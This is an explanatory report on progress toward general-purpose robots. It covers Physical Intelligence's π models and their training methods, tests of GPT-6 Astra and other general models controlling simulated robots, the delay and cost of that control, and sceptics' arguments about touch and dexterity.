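A robot that works only in rooms from its training data would fail any reasonable reading of the forecast. π0.5's developers tested the model in three real homes it had never been in, using wheeled robots with two arms and simple grippers, and it succeeded consistently in all three. The robots followed instructions such as "place the dishes in the sink", and also had to put things away in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket. Many of the chores took two to five minutes. The developers ran ten trials of each chore and gave partial credit, so moving half the dishes scored about 50%.

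To find out what made this possible, the team trained versions of the model on data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations and tested them in mock kitchens and bedrooms. The number of distinct training examples was the same for each version, so any improvement had to come from the variety of places. Performance generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as a control trained on data from the test rooms.

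This is the best evidence so far that robots can generalise to new homes without an impossible amount of data. The wheeled robots contributed only about 400 hours of recordings, from about 100 homes. The rest of the data came from other robots, from the web, and from people who talked the robot through chores one step at a time. Models trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test rooms. Removing the web data made no clear difference to how well the robot did whole chores, but it made the robot worse at picking out kinds of object that its robot data didn't include.

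However, the chores left a lot of room for error. A plate, for example, can land almost anywhere in a sink. The robot had persistent trouble with unfamiliar drawer handles and with spills that its arm hid from the camera. It sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. It also had little memory. In March 2026, Physical Intelligence added short- and long-term memory to its models for tasks longer than ten minutes.

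### Learning from practice

A policy that copies people also copies their slowness and their slips, and teleoperation makes both worse. To do better than its recordings, a robot has to practise. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, developed a form of reinforcement learning for this that they call Recap. Unlike OpenAI's Dactyl, which practised in simulation, their robots practise on real shirts and cardboard boxes. One round goes as follows:

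1. The robot attempts the task many times, and a person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over to correct a mistake.
2. A second network, called the *value function*, learns to look at the camera images and predict how many time steps remain before the task is done. Failed attempts count as extremely long.
3. The program uses these predictions to grade every movement. Suppose the value function predicts 400 remaining steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 320. The robot has made 80 steps of progress in 50, so the movement has an *advantage* of +30. If the prediction had fallen only to 390, the advantage would be −40.
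4. The policy trains on all the attempts, good and bad, with a line of text beside each movement. The line reads "Advantage: positive" if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" if not. Human corrections always count as positive.

When the robot is in use, the program puts "Advantage: positive" in every request. Bad attempts are useful training data because they teach the policy what the negative label means. Two established methods performed far worse than this one when given the same data on folding T-shirts and shorts.

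| Task | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | Two rounds of 300 attempts, no human corrections | 50% more items folded per hour, over 90% success |
| Assemble, label and stack boxes | Two rounds of 600 attempts alone and 360 with corrections | Twice as many boxes per hour, about 90% success at folding and at labelling |
| Fold one T-shirt with the collar facing up | Two rounds of 600 attempts, no human corrections | 97% success from a starting position that often defeated the earlier policy |

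Practice more than doubled the robot's successes per hour at making espresso and folding a wider range of laundry, and roughly halved its failures. The team also ran the robot as a barista for 13 hours and had it fold unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption.

A robot that works all day still needs regular help at a 90% success rate. An espresso counted as a success only if the robot made it within 200 seconds. If every attempt takes that long and one in ten fails, the robot needs help almost twice an hour. If each intervention takes five minutes, one supervisor could look after six robots at most. That might be profitable in a factory or a chain of cafés, and further practice should improve it.

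The time and labor that practice takes are harder to avoid. Two rounds of practice at folding shirts took at most 33 hours of robot time, but practice on the boxes may have taken up to 320 hours, and people had to judge the attempts and reset the scene. A company can easily afford that for one job it does thousands of times a day, but nobody will pay for it for each of the fifty chores in a household, most of which the robot might do once a week.

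Simulation is a cheaper alternative, and Skild AI has returned to it with its model S1. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that S1 trained on drills based on human movements, then accumulated over 140 years of simulated football against recent versions of itself. It then controlled a real humanoid playing against people, setting the angle of every joint 50 times a second. Football is a very good test of balance and quick reactions, but it doesn't test the use of fingers, and Skild's announcement doesn't establish any improvement on commercial tasks.

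### From specialists to one model

Practice with Recap produces a specialist model for each task. π0.7 is an attempt to match their quality with a single model trained on data that includes clumsy demonstrations, failures and the specialists' attempts.

Training on a mix of good and bad recordings usually produces a mediocre policy. Ai and colleagues avoided this by extending the labelling idea from Recap. The request that accompanies each recording includes its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. When the robot is at work, the request specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a speed higher than in about 85% of the recordings. With these labels, the single model matched the Recap specialists at laundry, espresso and boxes, and was faster at boxes and varied laundry. It did worse on all of these tasks when trained without the labels or without the recordings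 of robots working alone.

In the most impressive test, Ai and colleagues asked π0.7 to fold a shirt with two UR5e arms, on which they had never recorded laundry folding. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry data mostly on a pair of small, light arms, while the UR5e arms are long, heavy industrial machines that approach the table from its sides. Operators of the small robot tended to tilt the gripper to trap the cloth against the table, but on the large robot π0.7 gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited that robot's arms better.

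Ten of the company's most experienced teleoperators tried the same task. They had an average of 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with the UR5e. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, compared with 80% for π0.7. A person using their own hands would hardly ever fail, so the robot is still worse than a person at folding shirts. But the result suggests that a company can record a skill on a cheap robot and use it on an expensive one, which would make robot data much more useful.

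π0.7 had more trouble with new tasks than with new robots. When the team asked it to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it managed part of the job after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, and the team then used those spoken steps to train a planner that could give the instructions instead. The air fryer wasn't entirely new to the model, though. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company's own summary, reports that a long search of the training data turned up two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer, and some related ones in a public dataset.

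π0.7 also pays more attention to instructions than its predecessors. Its training data included many recordings of robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. Asked to do the reverse, earlier models struggled against the habit, while π0.7 could put the dishes in the bin as requested.

Skild's S1 instead attempts a new task after a person shows it one video, with no change to the model's weights. This is *in-context learning*, which language models have done for years. If it works reliably outside Skild's demonstrations, it would remove much of the need to record or practise every chore.

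### Models that predict video

VLAs' knowledge of the world comes from pictures and captions, which contain little information about what happens when something tips over. *World-action models* are instead built from networks trained to predict the next frames of a video. Developers train such a network further to output together what the robot's cameras will see next and the movements that will cause it.

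Like OpenAI's earlier plan to build on Sora, this approach is attractive because most of the learning needs no robot. Robot recordings serve mainly to connect the pictures to motor commands. An observation from π0.7, a VLA with a separate image generator, supports this. Ai and colleagues found that training went much faster when the policy could see a picture of the near future, because it then only had to work out which movement leads from the current picture to the future one. They included such pictures in only a quarter of the training examples.

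The drawback is that generating video takes a lot of computation, and a robot can't wait for it. *GigaWorld-Policy-0.5* (2026), which presents one such model, includes the words "Faster and Stronger" in its subtitle. Chinese laboratories are working on both approaches. *PhysBrain 1.5* (2026) cites a VLA from Alibaba's Qwen team as well as Qwen-RobotWorld, which predicts video from written instructions.

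### What more data buys

Language models improved predictably as developers gave them more text and computing power. The case for training models specially for robots depends on those models improving in a similar way with more robot data. The training datasets have grown, from about 10,000 hours of robot recordings for π0 in 2024 to tens of thousands of hours for π∗0.6 a year later.

In August 2026 Dyna Robotics (2026), a Californian company, announced DYNA-2, a world-action model first trained on more than a million hours of first-person video of people, or about 170 years of waking life. Dyna claimed to have found the "first true scaling law in robotics", meaning a regular relationship between the amount of data and the model's performance. If the law holds, it matters a great deal, because head-mounted cameras cost far less than robots with operators. But the claim comes from a press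 release, and scaling laws often describe how well a model predicts its data, which can improve without the robot getting better at its tasks. Human video also doesn't record the forces people apply, and human hands can do much that a two-fingered gripper cannot.

The controlled experiments from Physical Intelligence are smaller but easier to interpret. In one, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed and trained on the best 30%, 50% or 80%, or on all of them. The policy kept improving as they added lower-quality data if the data had quality labels, but without labels the extra data could make it worse. In another, removing the fifth of the robot data with the greatest variety of tasks sharply reduced performance on unfamiliar tasks, while removing a random fifth made much less difference.

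Together with the result on the number of homes, this suggests that hours of recording are a poor measure of how useful training data is. A thousand hours of one robot folding towels would probably do less for a general robot than fifty hours in fifty kitchens. This favours companies with varied customers over those whose robots all do the same job in similar warehouses. Sceptics mainly question whether anyone can collect enough varied data by 2027.

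### Speed, and tasks outside the training data

Models trained for robots have a clear lead in speed. π0.7 has about 5 billion parameters and sends commands to most of its robots 50 times a second, while GPT-6 Astra pauses for seconds between movements, as Williams reports. Small models can also be safer, because a model that runs on the robot doesn't depend on a connection to a distant data centre, which could fail. Multiverse Computing shrank π0.5 by 60% so that it fits on a small computer with 8 gigabytes of memory, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Robotics & physical AI*. Physical Intelligence gives up some of this advantage by running many customers' models in the cloud, and a few of those customers have had network problems.

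Specialized models' lead in skill is less secure. GPT-6 Astra, which had no special training for robots, briefly ranked above π0.5 on a robot-control benchmark. The comparison favored Astra, because π0.5 was 17 months older and Physical Intelligence had since released much better models. Still, few people in the field would have expected that result. On another public benchmark, MolmoSpaces, the original π0.5 scored only 20.5%, far below its results in its developers' own tests.

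Ai and colleagues report that π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks in its training data, but 60 to 80% of the time on new tasks or on known tasks with a robot that has never done them. They also admit that their dataset is so large that they can't always tell whether a task is really new.

Even so, success rates of 60 to 80% would make the demonstration standard look achievable. Suppose outsiders name ten tasks and the robot has to complete at least six. A robot with a 60% chance of completing each task would pass about 63% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would pass about 97% of the time. The real odds are lower because Physical Intelligence chose the tasks behind its figures. Many were short, such as wiping a pair of headphones or pressing the plunger of a coffee pot, while outsiders might ask the robot to untangle a cable or change a duvet cover.

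Paid work requires much better than 80%, so Physical Intelligence still relies on training for each job. In October 2026 it opened a service that lets other companies upload their own recordings, adapt its latest models and run them on their own machines (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). One user, a firm in Utah, has a wheel loader that fills dump trucks with nobody in the cab. Another, Almond, had a robot smoothing the edges of parts for its own assembly after four days of work with the service. Both companies record demonstrations, train the model, test it, and use the failures to decide what to record next.

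Four days is much faster than programming a factory arm the traditional way, so a robot can start on one job and collect data there well before a general model is ready. But if customers have to collect recordings for every new job, the robot, though adaptable, is still some way from doing whatever anyone asks.

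## The case that general-purpose AI models can run robots

People have written about almost all everyday tasks, so general-purpose models already hold a great deal of knowledge about chores. If such a model could also work out the movements, a robot would not need recordings of each new job. In autumn 2026 several research groups found that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI sells mainly for office work, programming and science, could work out the movements surprisingly often in simulation. Optimists think robotics is becoming one more use of general intelligence.

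They also argue that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would keep improving their general-purpose models even if there were no robots, because customers pay to use the models for writing software and doing research. If each new version also controls robots better, robotics companies get that progress at almost no extra cost.

### From choosing skills to choosing movements

Before 2026, a language model in a robot usually planned the robot's actions while another program controlled its movements. Google's SayCan, from 2022, is probably the best-known example. Its robot had a fixed list of skills learned in advance, such as finding a sponge or going to the table. At every step, the language model estimated how well each skill fitted the instruction, and a network trained on robot data estimated how likely the skill was to succeed from where the robot stood. SayCan multiplied the two estimates and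 ran the skill with the highest result.

Suppose somebody spills a drink and asks for help. Picking up a sponge might score 0.6 for relevance but, with no sponge in view, only 0.1 for feasibility, and multiplying the two gives 0.06. Finding a sponge might score 0.3 for relevance and 0.9 for feasibility, which gives 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. This is a sensible way to plan, but the robot can only do what is on its list of actions.

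Later systems had the language model write short programs or mark where the gripper should go (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, 2026). A few groups tried to do without the second program. One got GPT-4 to output whole paths for a gripper but still needed separate software to find the objects. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that leading models still completed at most 5.5% of a set of simulated tasks when they controlled the robot directly.

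OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and didn't present it as a robot model. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has long tables of results for coding, mathematics, computer use and security, but none for robots. Two of the results did suggest that it might be useful for robots. Astra scored 92.7% on a test of finding small items on a computer screen, up from 76.9% for its predecessor, and 95.9% on a test of computer-aided design, up from 83.3%. Williams writes that the 3D models in OpenAI's launch videos led people to ask whether the same spatial skill would work on a robot.

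OpenAI has published little evidence of its own since then. One of its robotics staff posted the painting video, and in November its developer account shared another company's results for GPT-6.2 Astra. Nearly all the detailed numbers therefore come from outside groups, many of them in China. OpenAI didn't say in the launch post whether it trained Astra on recordings from its San Francisco robot laboratory, so the model may have been trained on more robot data than its users assume.

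### One control cycle

Zhang and colleagues gave Astra a simulated robot with two arms and two grippers, and didn't train it any further. One cycle of control goes as follows:

1. The software sends Astra three colour images, one from a camera on the robot's head and one from each wrist. With them come 14 numbers, seven for each arm: the gripper's position in three directions, its three angles, and how far open it is.
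2. Astra writes a short note on what the images show and why it is about to move, then sets new targets for any of the 14 numbers. It might lower the right gripper to 0.78 metres and leave everything else alone.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target, computes the joint angles and plans a path to them. If the target is out of reach, Astra gets an error message and the arm stays still.
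4. The arm follows the path, taking 25 commands a second.
5. The software sends new images and reports how far the gripper ended up from its target, for example 20 millimetres.

This repeats until Astra completes the task, gives up, uses 100 turns, or uses all the movement the simulator allows. Each request includes all of Astra's earlier notes but only the images from the last two turns. Astra has no depth sensor, so it has to judge distances from the images.

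Calculating the joint angles in step 3 is called *inverse kinematics*, and it involves no learning. For example, suppose an arm that moves in a single plane has two 30-centimetre links and must reach a point 30 centimetres out and 30 centimetres up. The cosine of the elbow angle is (x² + y² − a² − b²)/(2ab), where (x, y) is the target's position and a and b are the link lengths. Here it is (900 + 900 − 900 − 900)/1,800 = 0, so the elbow bends by 90 degrees. The upper link is horizontal and the forearm points straight up. A real arm with six joints needs more algebra, but factory robots have done this for decades.

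Astra therefore chooses every gripper position, while conventional software controls the motors. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a joint research team posted on a SenseNova website, found that Astra succeeded 15.56% of the time when it set gripper positions, compared with 9.72% when it set the joint angles itself.

### Results on RoboDojo

RoboDojo is a set of 42 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, with a public ranking of 40 trained policies. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each task. Its average success rate was 22.48%, compared with 19.34% for the best trained policy, DM0.5, and 6.91% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5.

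GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 0.88% with the same images and software. The improvement therefore came from the model, not from the software connecting it to the arm. A 25-fold rise between two models whose main customers are office workers is the best evidence that progress in general intelligence carries over to robots.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coping with new conditions | 30.50% | 10.95% | 8.17% |
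| Precision | 4.00% | 16.75% | 5.50% |
| Many steps | 8.25% | 19.50% | 14.67% |
| Memory | 38.67% | 47.44% | 4.56% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.00% | 2.08% | 1.67% |
| Average | 22.48% | 19.34% | 6.91% |

Astra's lead depends heavily on the open-ended tasks, where the trained policies hardly ever succeed. Without those tasks, DM0.5 would average 23.66% and Astra 20.36%. Astra also had a written description of each task and of how the simulator awards partial credit, which the trained policies lacked when they were tested.

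Astra and the trained policies differ widely on individual tasks. Astra completed an equation with the right block in 40% of attempts, and no trained policy ever did. But it built a tower in only 2% of attempts, against 78.7% for the best policy, and never inserted the tubes, which the best policy did 59.3% of the time. In one mahjong task, Astra could identify the tile that matched the opponent's play, but it failed all 50 attempts, while a trained policy completed 90%. Astra often seems to choose the right action but then knock something over while carrying it out.

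Astra corrects some of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues took eight pickup tasks that Astra could already do and randomly shifted the gripper by about 10 centimetres after every move. Astra still succeeded in three. When they secretly reversed the directions of movement, it succeeded in four, and in one of those runs it wrote that it had got forward and back the wrong way round. Eight attempts per condition is too few to measure anything precisely, but a policy that had only memorised movements would probably have failed them all.

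### Depth, touch and demonstrations

A general-purpose model can take in almost any information that fits into text or pictures. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* (Zhou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. On four hard tasks, Astra succeeded 47.5% of the time with colour images alone, 60% when it was also given the cameras' positions and lens settings, and 67.5% with a map of the distance to every visible surface.

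Touch made a bigger difference. On five tasks, including plugging in an HDMI cable and putting a bottle on a shelf, Astra's success rate was 14% with vision alone. Pictures from touch sensors in the gripper raised it to 30%, and the same forces written as numbers raised it to 50%. Engineers normally have to retrain a policy to use a new sensor, but Astra could use this one as soon as somebody described the readings in text. That is an advantage for a robot that has to do many different jobs.

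Demonstrations gave conflicting results. Zhang and colleagues showed Astra one example of each task, recorded with the objects in different places. Success fell from 22.9% to 17.9% when the example consisted of images and gripper positions, and to 12.9% when it was a text description. The smaller drop could be chance, but the larger one is hard to explain that way. In tests by Zhou and colleagues on five other tasks, success rose from 64% to 78% with written steps, and to 86% with written steps, video frames and recorded movements. It fell to 46% with only the first and last frames of a demonstration.

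The most likely explanation is that an example's effect depends heavily on its form and on how closely it matches the new scene. Astra may copy positions from an example even when the objects have moved. Zhang and colleagues also suggest that an example adds little when Astra already interprets the task correctly and lacks only precision.

### Demonstration packages and ten times the steps

*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* covers 12 benchmarks. Five test robot arms at a table, two test robot hands, three test navigation through buildings, one tests a humanoid that walks and handles objects, and one tests long household chores. The team wanted to find out how far Astra could get with every reasonable advantage, so they gave it two that Zhang and colleagues had not.

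The first was time to study. Developers normally train a policy on a benchmark's recorded demonstrations. The team instead had Astra examine the demonstrations before the test and write itself a package of notes and programs for each task. A typical package contained:

- instructions for the task and the order of its steps;
- numerical examples of successful movements and grasps;
- pictures of what each stage should look like;
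- short programs, for instance to find a recorded movement and adapt it to the scene;
- ways to check that a step has worked, and what to try if it hasn't;
- details of the robot and where the material came from.

The team then froze the package and started each test attempt afresh with it. On four humanoid tasks, packages raised the success rate from 70.8% to 90.8%. In one task, loading a ball into a box, Astra adjusted the recorded movements for a work surface 4 or 5 centimetres higher or lower than before, rather than simply replaying them.

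Astra's other advantage was that the team allowed it up to ten times as many movement steps as each benchmark permits. On RoboDojo, its success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9%. It reached 87.3% on a benchmark for robot hands and more than 95% on several table-top benchmarks.

The 81.9% shows that Astra can notice and correct many of its failures, but it isn't comparable with DM0.5's 19.34% because DM0.5 had only the normal number of steps. A simulated robot can also drop a cup twenty times without doing any damage. When Astra tipped over a simulated cup of liquid, it stood the cup up again and went on pouring, but the spill had already ruined the attempt. Extra steps helped much less on long routes through buildings, where Astra lost track of its plan.

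Astra often has trouble telling whether it has finished a task. In one attempt, it appeared from the head camera to have hung a mug on a peg, because the handle and the peg overlapped in the picture. The peg had not gone through the handle, and the mug ended up on the table. In a jigsaw task, it had all four pieces nearly in place but pulled them apart while trying to close the last gaps.

### Astra as the supervisor of a trained policy

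General-purpose models and trained policies have nearly opposite weaknesses, so it makes sense to combine them. The same team tried several combinations on RoboDojo, using a version of π0.5 trained for the benchmark.

| Who controls the robot | Success | Tokens used (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.91% | none |
| Astra sets goals and π0.5 carries them out unchecked | 5.83% | 0.4 |
| Astra alone | 15.56% | 2.6 |
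| Astra reviews π0.5's moves one at a time | 23.61% | 7.7 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's moves four at a time | 25.83% | 2.8 |
| Astra alone, with demonstration packages | 29.67% | 9.6 |
| Astra reviews π0.5's moves two at a time, with packages | 54.17% | 19.3 |

SayCan's division of labour did no better here than the trained policy alone. Results improved only when Astra could see each proposed movement before it happened and accept, change or reject it. Astra therefore seems to help mainly by judging movements, such as whether the gripper is heading for the right object and is close enough to let go, and less by planning.

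Reviewing four moves at a time used about a third as many tokens as reviewing every move, with no loss of success. The best arrangement more than doubled the success rate but used seven times as many tokens as reviewing four moves at a time. Its 54.17% success rate is a fairer measure of progress than the 81.9%, because it didn't depend on ten times the steps.

The Chinese robot company Galbot compared the same two kinds of control in *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026). The trained policy in each row below is a version of π0.5.

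| Simulated test | Astra alone | Trained policy alone | Astra reviewing the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboLab, ten one-armed tasks | 98% | 36% | 92% |
| RoboDojo, ten two-armed tasks | 26% | 16% | 48% |
| RoboCasa, 15 household tasks | 33% | 23% | 39% |
| Robot hands, ten tasks (score out of 100) | 16.6 | 44.2 | 61.6 |

Combining Astra with a trained policy usually works best, but the policy helps mainly on tasks that resemble its training. π0.5 had no training for the RoboLab tasks, so Astra probably wasted effort correcting its bad suggestions. In the household tests, Astra alone completed 56% of the multi-step tasks that were new to the policy, compared with 36% for the combination and 4% for the policy alone.

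In the ten RoboDojo tasks, 85.6% of the movement came directly from π0.5, and Astra supplied or corrected the rest. With robot hands, Astra's share was 12%. A few well-timed corrections, such as moving the wrist back toward an object that has slipped, can evidently keep an attempt from failing.

### Where trained policies win

Astra is worst at tasks that need many joints to move together while something presses against them. Galbot started it with a cylinder held securely in a five-fingered hand and asked it to keep turning the cylinder. A policy trained for the job kept the cylinder close to the required angle 76.9% of the time, compared with 0.51% for Astra. To turn an object in the hand, some fingers have to let go and find a new place while the others hold on, but Astra mostly kept holding the cylinder without moving its fingers to new places. OpenAI's Dactyl could already turn a block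 in a real robot hand in 2018.

Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested Astra on five benchmarks, where it had demonstrations to study. Astra led on two-armed tasks with grippers (76% against 66.8% for the next best method) and on tasks with touch sensors (72.5% against 62.9%). It also led on RoboDojo and was slightly behind the best method on a fourth benchmark. On the fifth, which uses a humanoid with jointed hands, Astra succeeded 18.96% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the best trained policy.

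Without demonstrations, Astra succeeded 11.1% of the time on tasks designed to be easy to understand but to require exact combinations of turning and moving. It also has trouble foreseeing how one action will affect the next. Asked to open a drawer and put a bowl in it, Astra opened the drawer, which then blocked its way to the bowl.

Walking is harder still for Astra when it has to describe whole-body motion. Galbot had it produce 1,625 consistent numbers at a time, covering half a second of movement, which a trained controller then followed. On one obstacle course, Astra failed to reach the goal in any of five attempts, although by the fifth it stayed upright for 30 seconds. A planner built for the purpose reached the goal in about 13 seconds.

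Astra does much better when it only has to decide where to go. In one test, it followed spoken-style directions through unfamiliar simulated buildings and reached the goal in 92% of attempts, compared with 72% for the best specialised navigation models. When asked to find a type of object, it succeeded in 82% of attempts in one set of buildings and 56% in another, but it often took long detours.

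### Claude, Gemini and newer GPT models

Testing other models can help show whether this ability is peculiar to how OpenAI trained Astra. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared four general-purpose models on a benchmark called RoboColiseum. Every model got the same cameras, software and instructions, with no task-specific advice. Gemini 4 Argon ran at a lower reasoning setting because it answered too slowly at the higher one.

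| Model | Overall | Following instructions | Spatial reasoning | General manipulation | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paimon (trained policy) | 77.5 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 86.5 |
| HiDream-O1-Embodied (trained policy) | 76.9 | 89.1 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 79.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 76.3 | 96.6 | 82.5 | 46.7 | 79.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76.0 | 99.4 | 78.3 | 45.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 70.9 | 95.5 | 77.7 | 40.0 | 70.4 |
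| Gemini 4 Argon | 66.9 | 85.9 | 69.4 | 38.8 | 73.4 |

These scores are out of 100 and include partial credit, so they look much better than success rates on RoboDojo. Claude and Astra scored about the same, but Claude used fewer tokens and cost less. Models from three companies can now control a simulated arm well enough to compete with policies trained specifically to do so, so OpenAI's result is unlikely to be luck.

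All four are weak at general manipulation, which includes pouring, scooping and using two arms together. They scored between 39 and 47 on it, while every trained policy in the comparison scored at least 63. None of them could stack a bowl, because they kept failing to grasp the rim. When Huang and colleagues told Astra in detail how to hold a pot, it held the pot more steadily, so part of the problem is choosing a grasp, not only carrying it out.

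General-purpose models are improving quickly. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra completed 41.2% of the tasks in XDOF's trials on physical arms, about twice GPT-6 Astra's rate two months earlier. New tests are also moving beyond arms fixed to a table. In the test described in Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a model controls a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. The model practises each task five times, keeps only its notes and code, and is then tested in ten scenes with different rooms and lighting.

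### Delay and cost

The most serious objection to direct control is that it's far too slow. On one set of table-top tasks that Astra nearly always completes, a single attempt took almost an hour and about a million tokens, according to *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?*. On RoboDojo, the robot moves for 8 to 76 seconds in a normal attempt, while Astra and its tools take 55 minutes on average, roughly 40 to 400 times as long.

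Other groups using different software got shorter times, but their robots were still slow. Zhou and colleagues measured averages of 7.8 to 28.4 minutes per attempt, about ten times as long as a trained policy took. In Huang and colleagues' tests, simple jobs such as picking up a block of the right colour took 32.5 minutes on average. When they stopped telling Astra how far each movement had missed its target, the average rose to 58 minutes.

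The delay is worst for walking. Thirty seconds of simulated walking required 250 requests to Astra. These averaged 39.86 seconds each, for a total of about two and three-quarter hours. Astra would have to be more than 300 times faster to keep up with the robot. The specialised planner took about 0.08 seconds per request.

In nearly all these tests, the simulator pauses while the model computes. The SenseNova team also built a simulated flat in which time keeps running, gave Astra a wheeled robot, and asked for things like breakfast. Astra correctly saw that an egg had set and decided to turn off the burner, but the burner wasn't turned off until about 90 seconds after the egg had set, and the egg charred. Astra also left a fridge open for nearly eight minutes while it carried fruit to the table. It kept pushing the handle of an unfamiliar tap, which needed to be turned, until the sink overflowed.

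Cost is less of a problem than it looks. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for Astra and $50 per million output tokens. But about 98% of the tokens in these tests were old text and images that the software sent again with each request, which OpenAI bills at a separate rate. The team's rule of thumb was a dollar per million tokens overall, so an hour-long attempt at an easy task costs about a dollar. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, calculated that one copy of Astra writing continuously costs about $6 an hour.

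Hard tasks are much more expensive because Astra uses more tokens and fails more often. In Galbot's 50 attempts on RoboDojo, Astra alone used 1.13 billion tokens and succeeded 13 times. At $1 per million tokens, that is about $87 per success. When Astra supervised π0.5, it used 625 million tokens and succeeded 24 times, or about $26 per success, which is still too expensive for a chore like clearing a table.

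The delay matters much more for some of the standards set out earlier than for others. A fair public demonstration of ten household tasks could allow an hour for each and might still impress the audience. A robot that does paid work has to be reasonably quick, although a customer might accept a slow one that tidies up overnight.

### Ways around the delay

The simplest remedy is to leave everything urgent to a fast program on the robot. Galbot did this with simulated humanoids. Astra chose a walking speed and direction, or where the wrists should go, and trained controllers kept the robot balanced with 50 commands a second. In one set of tasks that included bending, picking things up and passing them from hand to hand, the robot succeeded in 50 of 60 attempts. In another set of 30 tasks, Astra beat the best of three published learning methods on 13, but for these it also received exact information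 from the simulator that a real robot wouldn't have. 机器之心's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) describes an attempt to do without such a controller. Astra controlled a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, and the attempt lasted five seconds.

Astra can also write the fast program itself. Zhang and colleagues asked it to play a simulated piano with two five-fingered hands, which no model could do by thinking about each note. Astra wrote a controller that sends out 45 joint commands every 0.05 seconds, and improved the code over a series of practice runs. The finished code runs at full speed and costs almost nothing. This approach should suit repetitive jobs in predictable places, but it is less useful in a kitchen where something unexpected happens every few minutes.

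Faster and cheaper models will help too. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-6.1 Sol came fairly close to Astra at a much lower estimated cost, but was more fragile. When camera images were noisy, blocked or missing, its score for following instructions fell from 96 to 18, while Astra's fell from 99 to 68. OpenAI already sells a mode that runs Astra up to twice as fast for twice the price. But even if speed doubled every year, a 40-fold gap would take more than five years to close, so ordinary progress in speed won't make direct control practical by 2027.

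*Distillation*, which means training a small, fast model to imitate a large, slow one, could close the gap much sooner. Astra could take an hour on each attempt at a task in simulation, and developers could train a small policy on the successful attempts. That policy could then carry out the same movements at normal speed. Physical Intelligence has already done something similar by training π0.7 on the attempts of its specialist policies. But distillation works only for tasks that the large model can do at least sometimes, so it would not by itself fix Astra's trouble with tubes and towers.

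A general-purpose model may also prove most useful before the robot starts work. For example, it can help build simulations like the one OpenAI's engineers made for Dactyl. 机器之心 describes a researcher who gave Astra camera images and movement records from a real robot. Astra worked out the camera positions, rebuilt the scene and estimated its physical properties to produce a simulation in which a robot could practise.

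Galbot had Astra build scenes from video filmed by a person wearing a camera. In a kitchen with carefully measured camera positions, Astra's corrections reduced the average error in the shapes from about 36 to 25 millimetres, and using the furniture's known dimensions reduced it to 12. That is accurate enough for a robot to walk around but not always to pick things up, since the robot missed its grasp when a bottle was a few centimetres out of place. Galbot also tried three videos of people moving an apple. In one, the simulated robot completed the whole sequence of opening a pedal bin, dropping the apple in and letting the lid close. It lost the apple while lifting it in the other two.

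## The case that capable general robots are still years away

Sceptics of the 2027 forecast expect failures like the lost apple in Galbot's simulations to continue for years. They argue that today's robots lack a sense of touch, enough training data, and bodies durable and safe enough to work among people. Some of the leading sceptics build robots for a living, and not all of them doubt that general robots will arrive eventually.

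Rodney Brooks has built humanoids since 1992, first at MIT and later at his company Rethink Robotics, and he cofounded iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In September 2025, he wrote in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that it is "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to take over people's manual jobs within decades. He also has a commercial interest, because his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots. Investors who expect humanoids to do most jobs in two years have asked him why he bothers.

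### What cameras can't record

Networks trained on huge amounts of data transformed speech recognition, image labelling and language, and many robotics companies expect data to do the same for robots' ability to use their hands. Brooks points out that engineers in those three fields first put the data into a helpful form. For speech, they split sound into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. For images, they built networks that detect the same pattern anywhere in a picture, an idea from studies of cat and monkey brains. For language, they cut text into tokens.

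Nobody has a good way to record what a hand feels, store it and play it back. Figure and Tesla both announced in 2025 that they would train humanoids on video of people doing everyday tasks. Brooks thinks this is the wrong data to collect, because video doesn't record touch.

The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Merkel cells respond to gentle indentation, which reveals shape and texture. Meissner corpuscles detect the tiny vibrations of an object starting to slip. Pacinian corpuscles, deeper in the skin, detect other vibrations, and Ruffini endings detect stretching. Sensors in the muscles and tendons measure how far each muscle has stretched and how hard it is pulling.

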